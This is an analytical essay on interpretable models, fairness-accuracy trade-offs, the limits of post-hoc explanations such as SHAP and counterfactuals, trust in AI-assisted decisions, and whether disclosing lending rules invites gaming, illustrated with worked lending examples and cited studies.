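### Accuracy and interpretability

Breiman thought that accuracy generally required complexity. In 2001 he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman was grading the trees his own 1984 software built. That software chose one split at a time and never searched for the best tree overall, which computers can now do in seconds or minutes.

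Rudin's best-known example is about lending. The credit-scoring company FICO released data with 23 facts about each loan applicant's credit history for a competition to explain black-box models. The organisers thought no interpretable model would be accurate enough. Rudin and her colleagues compared several models on the data.

| Model | Accuracy on new applicants |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 69.7% |
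| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (many trees added together) | 72.3% |
| One decision tree with seven leaves | about 72% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model (interpretable) | 73.8% |

Accuracy varied by about two points from one test sample to another, so most of these differences mean little. The tree with seven leaves sorts every applicant into one of seven categories, and a loan officer could follow it on paper. A bank with these data would lose no measurable accuracy by using it. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* proves that some complex model always improves on a simple one, but the improvement may be too small to notice.

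Simple models may do unusually well on the FICO data, because the applicants seem to come from an unusually risky group whose behaviour is hard to predict. Rudin and colleagues say they see very similar results on a great many other datasets. But Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* that developers often have to choose between interpretable models with limited performance and black boxes. They offer this as the motivation for their project and don't measure it, but they have images, text and time series in mind as well as tables.

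Rudin largely agrees with them about images and text. She accepts that enormous neural networks dominate both fields, and the right answer there isn't random, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Her argument covers problems like loan default, where one of two people with identical forms may repay and the other default. A bank can draw on her argument if it scores applicants from a form, but if it has a language model read their letters, it can't assume that a readable substitute exists.

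House prices are a less clear case. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that tree-based models usually predict them better than linear ones. But Rudin counts many models besides linear ones as simple, so this evidence doesn't show that assessors need a model taxpayers can't follow.

### When the price of fairness is small

The trade-off for a system on the frontier may also be too small to matter. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four settings where an organisation can help only a fraction of those who need it. A Kansas county wanted to offer mental health care to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose had more apartment buildings than its safety inspectors could visit. El Salvador wanted to support 10,000 students likely to drop out. The fourth setting was a crowdfunding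 site for American schools, which they built from public data without a partner organisation.

Rodolfa and colleagues measured fairness by *recall*, the share of those in need whom the programme reaches. Equal recall across groups is also called equal opportunity. Before any adjustment, recall in the Kansas programme was 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity among students reached 250%. The researchers then gave each group its own cut-off, chosen to equalise recall while keeping the total number of people selected the same, and tested the cut-offs on later data. Precision, the share of those selected who were in need, never changed by more than one percentage point.

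They suggest that the trade-off was small because the programmes were small. Near the top of a long list, people just above and just below the cut-off are about equally likely to be in need, so swapping some of them makes little difference. They expect a larger trade-off when a programme reaches further down its list, or when the data are much less predictive for one group. This is a reason for caution about lending, because a bank that approves most applicants reaches far down its list. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also considered separate cut-offs, in decisions about detaining defendants, and estimated a larger trade-off.

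Separate cut-offs for each group worked best in these studies, but lending law may not allow them. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, tried alternatives such as removing group membership from the data, resampling the training data and building fairness into the training. These worked inconsistently, and only separate cut-offs reliably removed the disparities.

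Later studies differ on how large the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is. *FairJob* (2024), which uses data from job advertising, reports that the loss of accuracy is often small. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) found differences of at most 0.06 on five datasets and concluded that fairness did not substantially harm accuracy, though a six-point difference would be large for a lender. In *FairPlay* (2025), where people worked together to remove bias from a dataset, accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.63 in three user studies and to 0.69 in a fourth. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) concludes that most researchers still think the trade-off exists everywhere, and cites a finding that it grows with the correlation between a person's group and the outcome.

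Some of the accuracy that models seem to lose when they are made fairer may be due to bad labels, the recorded outcomes from which a model learns. *ABCFair* (2024) trained models on biased labels from a school performance dataset that also has unbiased labels. Fairer models looked less accurate when tested against the biased labels but were more accurate when tested against the unbiased ones. Few datasets allow this check. According to *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), research on competing kinds of fairness relies heavily on a few benchmarks such as COMPAS, whose labels are arrests.

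### How understanding finds the room for improvement

A hospital algorithm shows how a better label can help. It scored patients by how much they were predicted to cost, which is not the same as how ill they would be, and the hospital automatically enrolled the top 3% in a programme of intensive care management. In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the records of 48,784 patients and trained replacement algorithms to predict the number of chronic illnesses instead. The averages below are from one of their seven test samples.

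| | Illnesses per enrolled Black patient | Illnesses per enrolled white patient | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's algorithm | 6.33 | 5.14 | 1.19 |
| Replacement | 7.44 | 7.35 | 0.09 |

Under the old algorithm, the Black patients in the programme were sicker on average than the white ones. The replacement selected sicker patients from both groups and almost closed the gap. The improvement depended on understanding what the model had learned to predict. A feature attribution for one patient would have explained her score without showing whether the score measured the right thing.

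But the improvement depends on what accuracy means. When Auerbach and colleagues redefined it as finding the patients who would cost the most, their test no longer showed that the hospital could do better on both counts. A doctor who wants to reach the sickest patients gives up nothing by switching to the replacement, but a manager who wants to control spending might. Understanding the label shows them what they disagree about, but it doesn't make them agree.

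An interpretable model can also help people find errors in the data. From 2007, Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using dispatchers' notes and records of underground equipment that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods predicted no better than logistic regression, which power engineers could understand. Their comments helped her team correct the data and refine the problem. Rudin recalls that this improved accuracy, but she gives no figures, and nobody tested whether post-hoc explanations of a complex model would have helped the engineers as much.

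Lenders can use the same approach to reduce disparities. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a practitioners' account, describes how a bank might find that one credit score causes most of the disparity in its model and then look for another variable that predicts about as well and does less harm.

American lenders often keep this understanding from those who could use it. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Many said that firms strictly separate the people who build a model from those who test it for discrimination. Firms fear that developers who see racial data will use it, which could count as treating applicants differently by race. One engineer said that developers whose model failed were told only that they had to change it, so they didn't know how. Another firm gives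 its developers an automatic bias check but limits how often they can run it, to keep them from working out the demographic data from the results.

The searches vary widely. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining, which several considered useless for complex models. A few firms build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one that performs within 1–2% of the best, which amounts to searching the Rashomon set. Others accept no loss of performance, and one interviewee had heard modellers object to a change of 0.000001 in a standard measure of how well a model ranks applicants. Another complained that firms let a model get several per cent worse with age before retraining it, yet wouldn't accept a similar loss for fairness.

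Even when a search finds a fairer model, the business side makes the final decision and can reject it as too costly. Interviewees said lenders did this work mainly because regulators inspected it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed liability for unintended disparities from its main rule on credit discrimination, so lenders now have less reason to look for improvements they could probably find.

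### A choice among equals is still a choice

The two rules for uncertain applicants are equally accurate but approve different people. Between 40 and all 200 of the uncertain applicants would get a different answer under the second rule, depending on how many applicants have both savings and a long employment history. *VAR* (Jin, 2025) cites research showing that such disagreement is common among equally good models. A refused applicant with a steady job and no savings won't agree that the second rule has no downside.

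The models also rely on different inputs. Rudin and colleagues tested this by scrambling one input at a time in the FICO data. When they scrambled a measure of how much of their available credit applicants were using, the logistic regression's error rose by 23% and the additive model's error didn't change. A bank using the logistic regression could truthfully tell an applicant that her credit card balances had counted heavily against her, even though an equally accurate model would not have used them. She might reasonably ask why the bank chose that model, and she couldn't learn that from an explanation of her score.

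### Measuring the frontier

The parties to a particular system can investigate whether they face a real conflict. For some simple classes of model, software can now list every good model, usually within minutes. One tool displays the 1,365 best small decision trees for the COMPAS data. A bank could score each tree in a list like this on accuracy, approval gaps and anything else its stakeholders care about, and show them the options.

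For other models, Auerbach and colleagues propose a statistical test. An analyst uses half of the data to look for a better model and the other half to check whether it is fairer and more accurate for each group, by more than chance would explain. The analyst repeats this with several random splits and uses the median result, which makes it harder to get the desired answer by picking a lucky split. For the hospital, the test showed that a 64% reduction in the disparity was possible with no loss of accuracy. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, provide a way to estimate the frontier and how far a given system is from the fairest point on it.

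Finding a better model proves that the conflict was at least partly avoidable, but failing to find one proves much less, because the search may have been too weak or the data too limited. If a bank says it searched for a fairer model and found none, a supervisor should ask how it searched. Removing one input at a time gives weak evidence that no fairer model exists, while testing several thousand candidate models gives much stronger evidence. Neither method shows what the bank could achieve with information it has never collected, and most of the gains in property tax came from adding information of that kind.

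## The view that explanations favour whoever gives them

Some researchers doubt that explaining an AI system settles conflicts among its stakeholders, because the party that writes the explanation chooses what to include and usually cares how the other party will react. More information need not help the weaker side if the stronger side selects it. A bank, for example, chooses what to tell its supervisor about its search for a fairer model, and what to tell an applicant about why it refused them.

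### Explaining to an opponent

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. When developers debug their own model, or a company builds a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who will use it, the setting is cooperative, and everyone wants the explanation to be as helpful as possible. When a bank refuses a loan, the setting is adversarial. The applicant wants grounds for contesting the refusal, and the bank can foresee this, so it would rather give her an explanation that offers none.

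People often learn from explanations given by others with different interests. Bordt and colleagues think this works because people deal with each other repeatedly. An expert who keeps giving false reasons will eventually lose people's trust, so she has a motive to tell the truth. An applicant who gets one explanation of one decision cannot put the same pressure on the bank.

The bank doesn't need to lie to give an explanation that favours it. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model has no single true reason for an output. There are many defensible ways to summarise how the inputs relate to the output, and whoever produces the explanation has to pick one. They used small public datasets and an invented one to test how much the choice matters.

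| What the provider chooses | What Bordt and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| The attribution method | Four methods gave markedly different charts for the same person and the same model |
| The counterfactual | Each person in a German credit dataset had more than 100 |
| The model | For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that made the same decision |
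| The reference data | In the invented dataset, a different comparison group moved almost all the weight from one input to another |

The last row concerns SHAP, which starts from the average score of a reference group chosen by the bank. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to the score of anyone who lives in a poor district, and half of all applicants live there. This adds 0.05 to the average score of all applicants, so an applicant from the district sees "district: +0.05" on her chart. If the bank compares her only with people from her own district, their average includes the full 0.10 and her chart shows "district: 0". Both charts are correct, but she can see that her address counted against her only from the first.

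Counterfactuals give the bank a similar choice. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* describes a woman who learns that she would have got a loan with an income above $3,000, ten more years in her job and a loan $100,000 smaller. The lender doesn't mention that it would also have approved her if she were a man. The same article notes that SHAP usually relies on random sampling, so two runs can show different inputs as important. A bank could run it several times and keep the chart it likes best.

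A regulator could take away some of this freedom by prescribing the method, its settings and the reference group, but the bank would still choose the model. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions, and the SHAP charts could differ even for a patient on whom the models agreed. When many models are equally good, a bank can pick a fairer one, but it can also pick one whose explanations cause it the least trouble, and a regulator would find it hard to object to a model that predicts well.

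A plausible chart also doesn't prove that the model is any good. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier to detect breast cancer with 96% accuracy, then trained it again on random labels, from which it could learn nothing. The SHAP charts for the two versions were hard to tell apart.

### How a faithful summary can hide bias

A bank can also mislead people with a summary of its whole model. Suppose its model refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants. It refuses 270 because they have missed payments or want too large a loan, and the other 30 only because they live in one poor district. The bank publishes only the rules about payments and loan size as a simple account of how it decides.

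| | Applicants | Refused by the model | Refused under the published rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor district | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Everywhere else | 900 | 240 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 270 |

The published rules match the model's decisions for 970 of the 1,000 applicants. A reader who hears that the summary is 97% faithful, and sees no mention of the district, will probably conclude that the bank treats everyone alike. But all 30 disagreements are in the poor district, where the model refuses 60% of applicants. Under the published rules, the refusal rate there would be 30%, close to the 27% refused elsewhere. Checking the summary separately for each district would expose the problem, since it matches only 70% of decisions in the poor one, but the bank has no reason to publish that figure.

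Researchers call this *fairwashing*. It can also work on explanations of single decisions. Many attribution methods probe a model with artificial applicants, some of them impossible, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A model could treat these invented people fairly while discriminating against real ones, and its charts would show no sign of discrimination. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites demonstrations that this can fool both SHAP and LIME, another popular attribution method. The paper describes fairwashing as a risk built into post-hoc explanation. It also cites evidence that explanations are systematically worse for demographic minorities, so the people with most reason to suspect discrimination may get the least help in proving it, even from an honest bank.

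### Who gets to ask the questions

This evidence shows that a bank could mislead applicants, but not how often banks do. The experiments used small datasets, and none involved a lender's real explanations.

Bordt and colleagues also distinguish quite sharply between cooperative and adversarial settings. A bank makes money from people who repay, so it gains if a refused applicant returns to ask for a smaller loan that she can afford. The bank and the applicant may want much the same thing from a counterfactual about the size of the loan. Their interests diverge most when an honest explanation would show that the bank had broken the law or made an embarrassing mistake.

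The bank could avoid part of the problem by using an interpretable model. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where the parties have opposed interests.

They would prefer an outside examiner to test the system directly. To check whether the bank's explanations reflect its decisions, an examiner must be able to submit made-up applicants and see the results. She then no longer needs the explanations, because she can run her own set of applicants through the model and compare approval or error rates between groups. In the example above, she would find the poor district's refusal rate without reading any charts.

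This narrows the objection. Information can help the weaker party if someone on her side decides what to look for. A single refused applicant can't do this, but Bordt and colleagues mention that applicants could pool the decisions and explanations they receive and look for patterns.

### Explanations and trust

A provider has less reason to manipulate explanations if people respond to them critically. Two older experiments suggested that the response is complicated. René Kizilcec reported in 2016 on students whose grades came from their classmates' assessments and an algorithm. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they were told how it worked. Giving them still more detail lowered their trust again. In 2018 Markus Langer and others reported that information about an automated hiring procedure made it seem more transparent but made people less willing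 to accept it.

Both findings give reason to doubt that providers will volunteer the right amount of information. A student may trust her grade most when she has less information than she needs to check it. An employer that cares mainly about acceptance might decide to say little about its hiring software.

Later research finds that explainability and trust are usually correlated, but weakly. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.22. On a simple reading, explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They left out qualitative studies that reported no statistics. The studies they included covered many kinds of system and explanation, so the average may be a poor guide to any one kind.

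A positive correlation also doesn't show the trust is deserved. Atf and Lewis borrow a distinction between *trust enforcement*, which presents selected information to make people trust a system, and *trust empowerment*, which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide. Either could produce a correlation of 0.20. A bank would count as having explained its model whether it showed applicants the flattering chart or the damaging one.

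People do sometimes consider who is giving an explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that gave residents a tool for tracking their carbon footprints. The detailed account of its calculations did little to change how residents felt about the tool, which they trusted mostly because they believed researchers had built it, not a company out for profit. Some people may reject a system whatever anyone tells them. The title of Mehrotra's case study of predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, quotes someone who seems to have held that view.

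### Explained rulings and fewer appeals

Whom trust serves matters especially in court, because a losing party gets a mistake corrected by appealing. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, describes an experiment in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. All participants answered on seven-point scales.

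| Average answer | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 after reading how the AI worked, 4.33 after reading how it reached its recommendation |

The shifts are considerable, although people who got an explanation still leaned slightly towards appealing. The release doesn't include how much answers varied within each group, which is needed to compare the effect with those in other studies. The participants also only imagined a loss, and someone who had really lost custody of a child or a large sum of money might react very differently to an explanation.

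The explanation leaves the court with fewer appeals to hear, whether or not the ruling was right. It spares the losing party the cost of a hopeless appeal if the ruling was right. But if the ruling was wrong, she is less likely to get it corrected, and any opponent keeps a victory he shouldn't have had. As the release describes it, the experiment varied the explanation but not the correctness of the ruling, so its results can't show which effect is larger.

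The bank faces the same problem. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people, 200 of whom would have repaid. Anyone refused can ask for a review, which always correctly determines whether they would have repaid. Without an explanation, half of them ask for a review. The bank then tries two explanations. The first soothes applicants and makes them all a little less likely to ask for a review. The second helps them tell whether the bank got their case wrong.

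| | Wrong refusals challenged | Right refusals challenged | All challenges | Mistakes left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 100 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 500 | 100 |
| Soothing explanation | 80 of 200 | 320 of 800 | 400 | 120 |
| Informative explanation | 140 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 380 | 60 |

Both explanations cut challenges by about a fifth or a quarter, but the soothing one leaves twice as many mistakes uncorrected. A manager who counts only challenges would think them about equally successful. The figures are invented, but they show why a drop in challenges is poor evidence that an explanation has helped the people who receive it.

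*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* argues that the ability to contest a ruling shows respect for the dignity of the people involved, as well as helping to correct mistakes. This fits the Dublin researchers' finding that a sense of respect was the strongest link between explanation and trust, accounting for 61 to 72% of the relationship. So an explanation might make people feel respected while making them less likely to correct an error. Whether it actually respects them seems to depend on whether it is true. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* asks whether an explanation of a court's AI should be faithful to how the system works or may be a plausible approximation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation might well produce the same ratings in an experiment as a faithful one.

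In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report two experiments in which ordinary people saw proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human judge. The gap narrowed when the parties got a hearing before the AI and when its decisions were easier to interpret. The gap seemed to come mostly from beliefs about how accurate the result was and how thoroughly the judge had considered the case. If so, a court could make an AI judge seem fairer by convincing people that it is accurate, whether or not it is.

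Courts have begun to use AI. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) reports that the justice system in England and Wales is adopting AI faster than anyone can independently evaluate its effects on the public.

### When the advice is wrong

The loan officer at the bank reads an explanation before the applicant does. If the explanation makes her more willing to follow a bad score, the applicant suffers, even though nobody set out to mislead either of them.

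Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, tested something close to this in hiring. They asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score they believed came from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate, and the other three understated the applicant's suitability by 40%. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications had affected each score.

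The charts for the wrong scores contained visible mistakes. One showed an applicant's final grade counting strongly against her, although her CV showed that the grade was above average. Hunsicker and colleagues expected participants to compare the two and notice the error.

Participants noticed that something was wrong with the inaccurate scores. Their own ratings differed from these by 27 points out of 100 on average, compared with 15 points for the accurate scores. But participants who saw the charts gave ratings closer to the inaccurate scores than those who didn't. The charts made no significant difference when the scores were accurate. Participants who saw the charts also rated their understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.04 out of 5 compared with 2.58.

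The effect was small, with a correlation of −0.17 between seeing the charts and departing from a wrong score. The researchers found it in an exploratory analysis after their main prediction had failed, although they had noted beforehand that explanations might persuade people instead of informing them. Only about 40% of the participants had experience as recruiters, and the study tested only one type of chart. Still, every wrong score was too low, so the charts made participants more likely to underrate people. Participants who saw the charts didn't report trusting the system any more than the others did, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect.

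Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied why people follow bad advice. Their 200 participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, saw an AI model's answer and could then change their minds. The researchers had tampered with the inputs so that the AI was right only half the time. About half of the participants also saw SHAP explanations. Across the twelve cars, participants on average abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one about once, and corrected their own mistake by following the AI only 0.6 times.

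The researchers then modelled how these changes of mind related to how transparent the AI seemed. After accounting for trust and sense of responsibility, people who found the AI transparent were less likely to adopt its wrong answers (a coefficient of −0.26). But they also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with adopting more wrong answers (+0.21 and +0.22). Overall, people who found the AI transparent were more likely to adopt its wrong answers, with a net effect of +0.17.

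This evidence against explanation is weaker than it may seem. The experimenters randomly assigned who got an explanation, but they couldn't do the same for who found the AI transparent. People who like AI may both call it transparent and follow its advice. The correlation between receiving an explanation and adopting wrong answers was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. The study gives a credible account of how explanations could mislead people, but doesn't establish that these explanations did so overall.

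Earlier evidence suggests that explanations often make little difference to the quality of decisions. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a meta-analysis of 44 studies from nine papers that found no significant difference in performance between people who got an AI's output with an explanation and people who got the output alone.

### The reply that explanations expose mistakes

Defenders of explanation can point out that an applicant often knows things the bank doesn't. If her chart shows that two missed payments raised her score, and she has never missed one, she can send the bank her statements and ask for a correction. She can do this even though the bank could have used another method or reference group, as long as the explanation mentions the false entry. Without an explanation, she might never have known that the bank had confused her with somebody else.

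Researchers have also found in some experiments that people use explanations sensibly. In *It seems smart but it acts stupid*, participants estimated jail terms in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI model. The researchers varied the model's accuracy and whether its explanations resembled a human's. Human-like explanations didn't raise trust in general, but they did when the model was accurate. If explanations simply persuaded people, one would expect them to have raised trust in the inaccurate model as well.

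Hunsicker and colleagues themselves cite earlier studies in which explanations helped people recognise wrong outputs. The title of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) claims a benefit, but the research the paper cites is more mixed. One experiment on picking mushrooms found that explanations improved people's decisions, while another found that feature-based explanations didn't help people detect an AI's mistakes about toxic comments online.

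These results need not conflict. An explanation probably helps most when it points to something the reader can check and has a reason to check. Hunsicker's participants could compare the charts with the CVs, but they were rating strangers in an online study that took about 13 minutes. The car buyers' "friend" in the Matschak experiment had no way to look up the true price. A refused applicant knows her own record and badly wants the loan, so she may read her chart much more critically than a loan officer with 40 files to get through.

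The bank can also change how its officers use explanations. Matschak and colleagues suggest several safeguards, which they didn't test. They based them on the results of a study in which participants never learned whether their answers were right. An officer could record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. The screen could show a warning that an explanation is only an approximation and a reminder that the final decision is hers. If she changes her mind after reading an explanation, the bank could require her to write down why.

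None of this fully answers the objection about opposed interests. A bank that wants to avoid complaints can leave the false entry off the chart, or choose a counterfactual that mentions only the size of the loan. The reply works best when the applicant can see all the information about her that the bank used, not just the part the bank considers worth explaining.

### What would settle the question

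Most of these experiments measured whether people trusted a system, accepted its decisions or followed its advice. To find out whom an explanation serves, researchers would have to measure whether people challenge wrong decisions more often than right ones, and whether the explanation widens that gap. In the invented example of 1,000 refusals, the gap is zero with no explanation or with the soothing one, and 40 percentage points with the informative one.

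Research on people who use AI advice has been moving in this direction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) is about measuring appropriate reliance, which broadly means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Matschak and colleagues counted good and bad changes of mind separately. Researchers could do the same for applicants and people who have lost in court.

Researchers would need cases in which they know the right answer. Real refusals don't provide these, but researchers could take old loans with known outcomes and present some of them to participants as refusals. They could pay participants for challenging the wrong refusals, and charge them a small amount for each challenge so that they don't challenge everything. They could also plant errors in some of the records and see which participants find them.

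Such an experiment should vary who chooses the explanation. One group could get an explanation from someone whose pay falls with every challenge, and another from someone who earns more when participants catch mistakes. If both groups caught wrong refusals equally well, the provider's interests would matter less than Bordt and colleagues fear. If the first group challenged fewer decisions of every kind and the second challenged mainly the wrong ones, the problem would be who chooses the explanation, and more explanations from the bank would not fix it.

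## Whether disclosing the decision rule helps people game it

Even an honest bank may have a reason not to explain its lending model. If applicants know what raises their scores, some will change their answers without becoming more likely to repay, and the scores will then predict repayment less well. Economists call this general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that measures stop working once people aim at them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, note that FICO keeps its exact scoring formula secret to make gaming harder. Separately, lenders want to protect trade secrets and stop rivals from using explanations to copy their models.

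### Features worth faking and features worth changing

Whether disclosing the rule helps applicants game it depends largely on why its features predict repayment. A *causal* feature affects whether an applicant repays, while a *correlational* one is only associated with repayment.

Suppose the bank lends through a phone app, and 1,000 people apply. Half of them keep their phones well charged, and 90% of these would repay, compared with 60% of the rest. Charging a phone doesn't help anyone repay a loan, but organised people tend to do both. Half of the 1,000 applicants have card debt, and 60% of these would repay, compared with 90% of the rest. The debt causes this difference, because card payments use up money that could go towards the loan. Anyone who clears the debt becomes 90% likely to repay. All the applicants could keep their phones charged, but only 200 of the 500 with card debt could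 afford to clear it. The bank earns 20 euros when a borrower repays and loses 100 when one defaults.

| The bank lends to people with | Loans | Repaid | Profit in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charged phone (secret rule) | 500 | 450 | 4,000 |
| A charged phone (disclosed rule) | 1,000 | 750 | −10,000 |
| No card debt (secret rule) | 500 | 450 | 4,000 |
| No card debt (disclosed rule) | 700 | 630 | 5,600 |

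Disclosing the phone rule ruins it, because everyone charges their phone and defaults rise from 50 to 250. This also hurts 200 of the new borrowers, who get loans they can't repay. Disclosing the debt rule raises the bank's profit and gets 200 more people a loan. The other 300 people with card debt gain nothing, because they can't afford to act on the information.

The two rules look equally good in the bank's past data. To tell them apart, the bank has to know what happens when people change the feature, and records of people who had no reason to change it don't show that.

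### A bank that expects gaming

People can fake a causal feature too. Real savings help a borrower repay, but an applicant can borrow money from relatives to raise her balance on the day the bank checks it.

Computer scientists study this problem under the name *strategic classification*. In the standard model, which Moritz Hardt and others set out in 2016, the bank moves first and publishes its rule. Each applicant then changes her features if this would get her approved and costs less than approval is worth to her. The bank foresees these changes and picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes once everyone has responded. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, write the applicant's choice as

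Δ(x) = the u that maximises f(u) − c(x, u).

Here x is her true set of features, u is the set she presents, and c(x, u) is the cost of changing x to u. The rule f gives 1 for approval and −1 for refusal, so she will accept a cost of up to 2 to turn a refusal into an approval.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have savings spread evenly between zero and ten months of their expenses. Those with at least five months would repay a loan and the others wouldn't. Each applicant is willing to borrow up to two months' worth from relatives to qualify. If the bank publishes a cut-off of five months, everyone with at least three can reach it, and the bank makes 200 bad loans to people with between three and five months. If it publishes a cut-off of seven, only people with at least five months of their own savings can reach it, and the bank makes no mistakes.

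But the 200 applicants with between five and seven months now have to exaggerate to get loans they deserve. Planning for gaming generally has this drawback, because a standard raised to offset cheating also excludes some qualified people who don't cheat.

### What secrecy costs when it leaks

If applicants knew nothing about the rule, none would borrow from relatives, and the bank could get every decision right by setting the cut-off at five months. Secrecy would then be best for the bank and for the applicants who would repay. The argument against secrecy is that applicants usually learn something about the rule.

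People sometimes try to work out a secret decision rule by pooling their data. Volunteers in Germany donated their credit records to a project that tried to reconstruct the formula used by SCHUFA, the country's credit-scoring company. Others experiment on the lender. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) repeats a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out how a phone-based lender approved loans, then stole $30,000 in a day. Manipulation can also make it harder for honest customers to borrow. An earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), reports that several lenders restricted lending after people had manipulated their systems.

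Applicants' partial knowledge of the rule can be worse for the bank than full knowledge. Suppose the bank keeps its cut-off at seven months but hides it, and applicants guess that it is 6.9. Those with a little less than that top up their savings to 6.9 months, while those who already have between 6.9 and 7 months think they're safe. The bank refuses both groups, and so turns away all 200 qualified applicants with between five and seven months of savings, even though the guess was wrong about only the 10 who started with between 6.9 and 7.

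A guess that is slightly too high does much less damage. If applicants believe the cut-off is 7.1 months, most top up to 7.1 and get their loans. Only the 10 who have between 5 and 5.1 months give up, because they think they can't reach the cut-off.

Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as the bank's error rate when it hides a rule minus its error rate when it discloses the same rule. In the example, this difference is 20 percentage points for the low guess and one point for the high guess.

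They also prove that secrecy makes the bank less accurate whenever it changes the decision for a share of applicants more than twice the disclosed rule's error rate. Hiding the rule can only turn approvals into refusals, so it can help the bank only by keeping out unqualified people whom the disclosed rule would have let in. If the disclosed rule is wrong about 5% of applicants, secrecy can correct at most that 5%. If secrecy changes the decision for more than 10%, it must therefore create more mistakes than it corrects. Below twice the error rate, secrecy can make the bank either more or less accurate.

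To estimate the price of opacity in lending, Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. They simulated applicants who could change six features, such as the size of the loan and how much of their card limits they were using, and who learned about the rule from other people's results. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few results. It was still about 4 points when each had seen 4,096, far more than a real applicant ever would. When applicants had few results to learn from, roughly half of the qualified people whom the disclosed rule would have approved were refused.

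The data also included a social network of Prosper's users, which showed who might lose most. One user would have got a loan on her true features, but nearly all of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and was refused. Another could have qualified with an easy change, but she had few contacts and wrongly concluded that it would take too much effort.

However, the study simulated the applicants' behaviour and measured accuracy against Prosper's own risk scores, not records of who repaid. The comparison is also somewhat biased against secrecy, because the bank hides its rule but sets the cut-off as if everyone knew it. A bank that could predict its applicants' guesses would choose a different cut-off. Ghalme and colleagues consider this possibility but think it less realistic.

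### Decisions made again and again

A bank that keeps updating its lending rule could make more mistakes by hiding the rule, even though applicants would always be a step behind. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker who judges people one at a time and can change the rule after each decision. If the current rule is hidden, people respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones, much as university applicants go by the cut-offs from past years. The paper compares the most mistakes the decision-maker could make with the rule hidden and with it revealed, and finds that hiding it can multiply this number by either of two factors.

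One factor, 1/(1 − γ), measures how long people's memories are, where γ is the weight they give each rule relative to the one that came after it. The factor is 2 if γ is 0.5 and 10 if γ is 0.9, and is roughly the number of past rules that still influence people. Intuitively, when the bank replaces a bad rule, applicants keep responding to the old one for about that many rounds.

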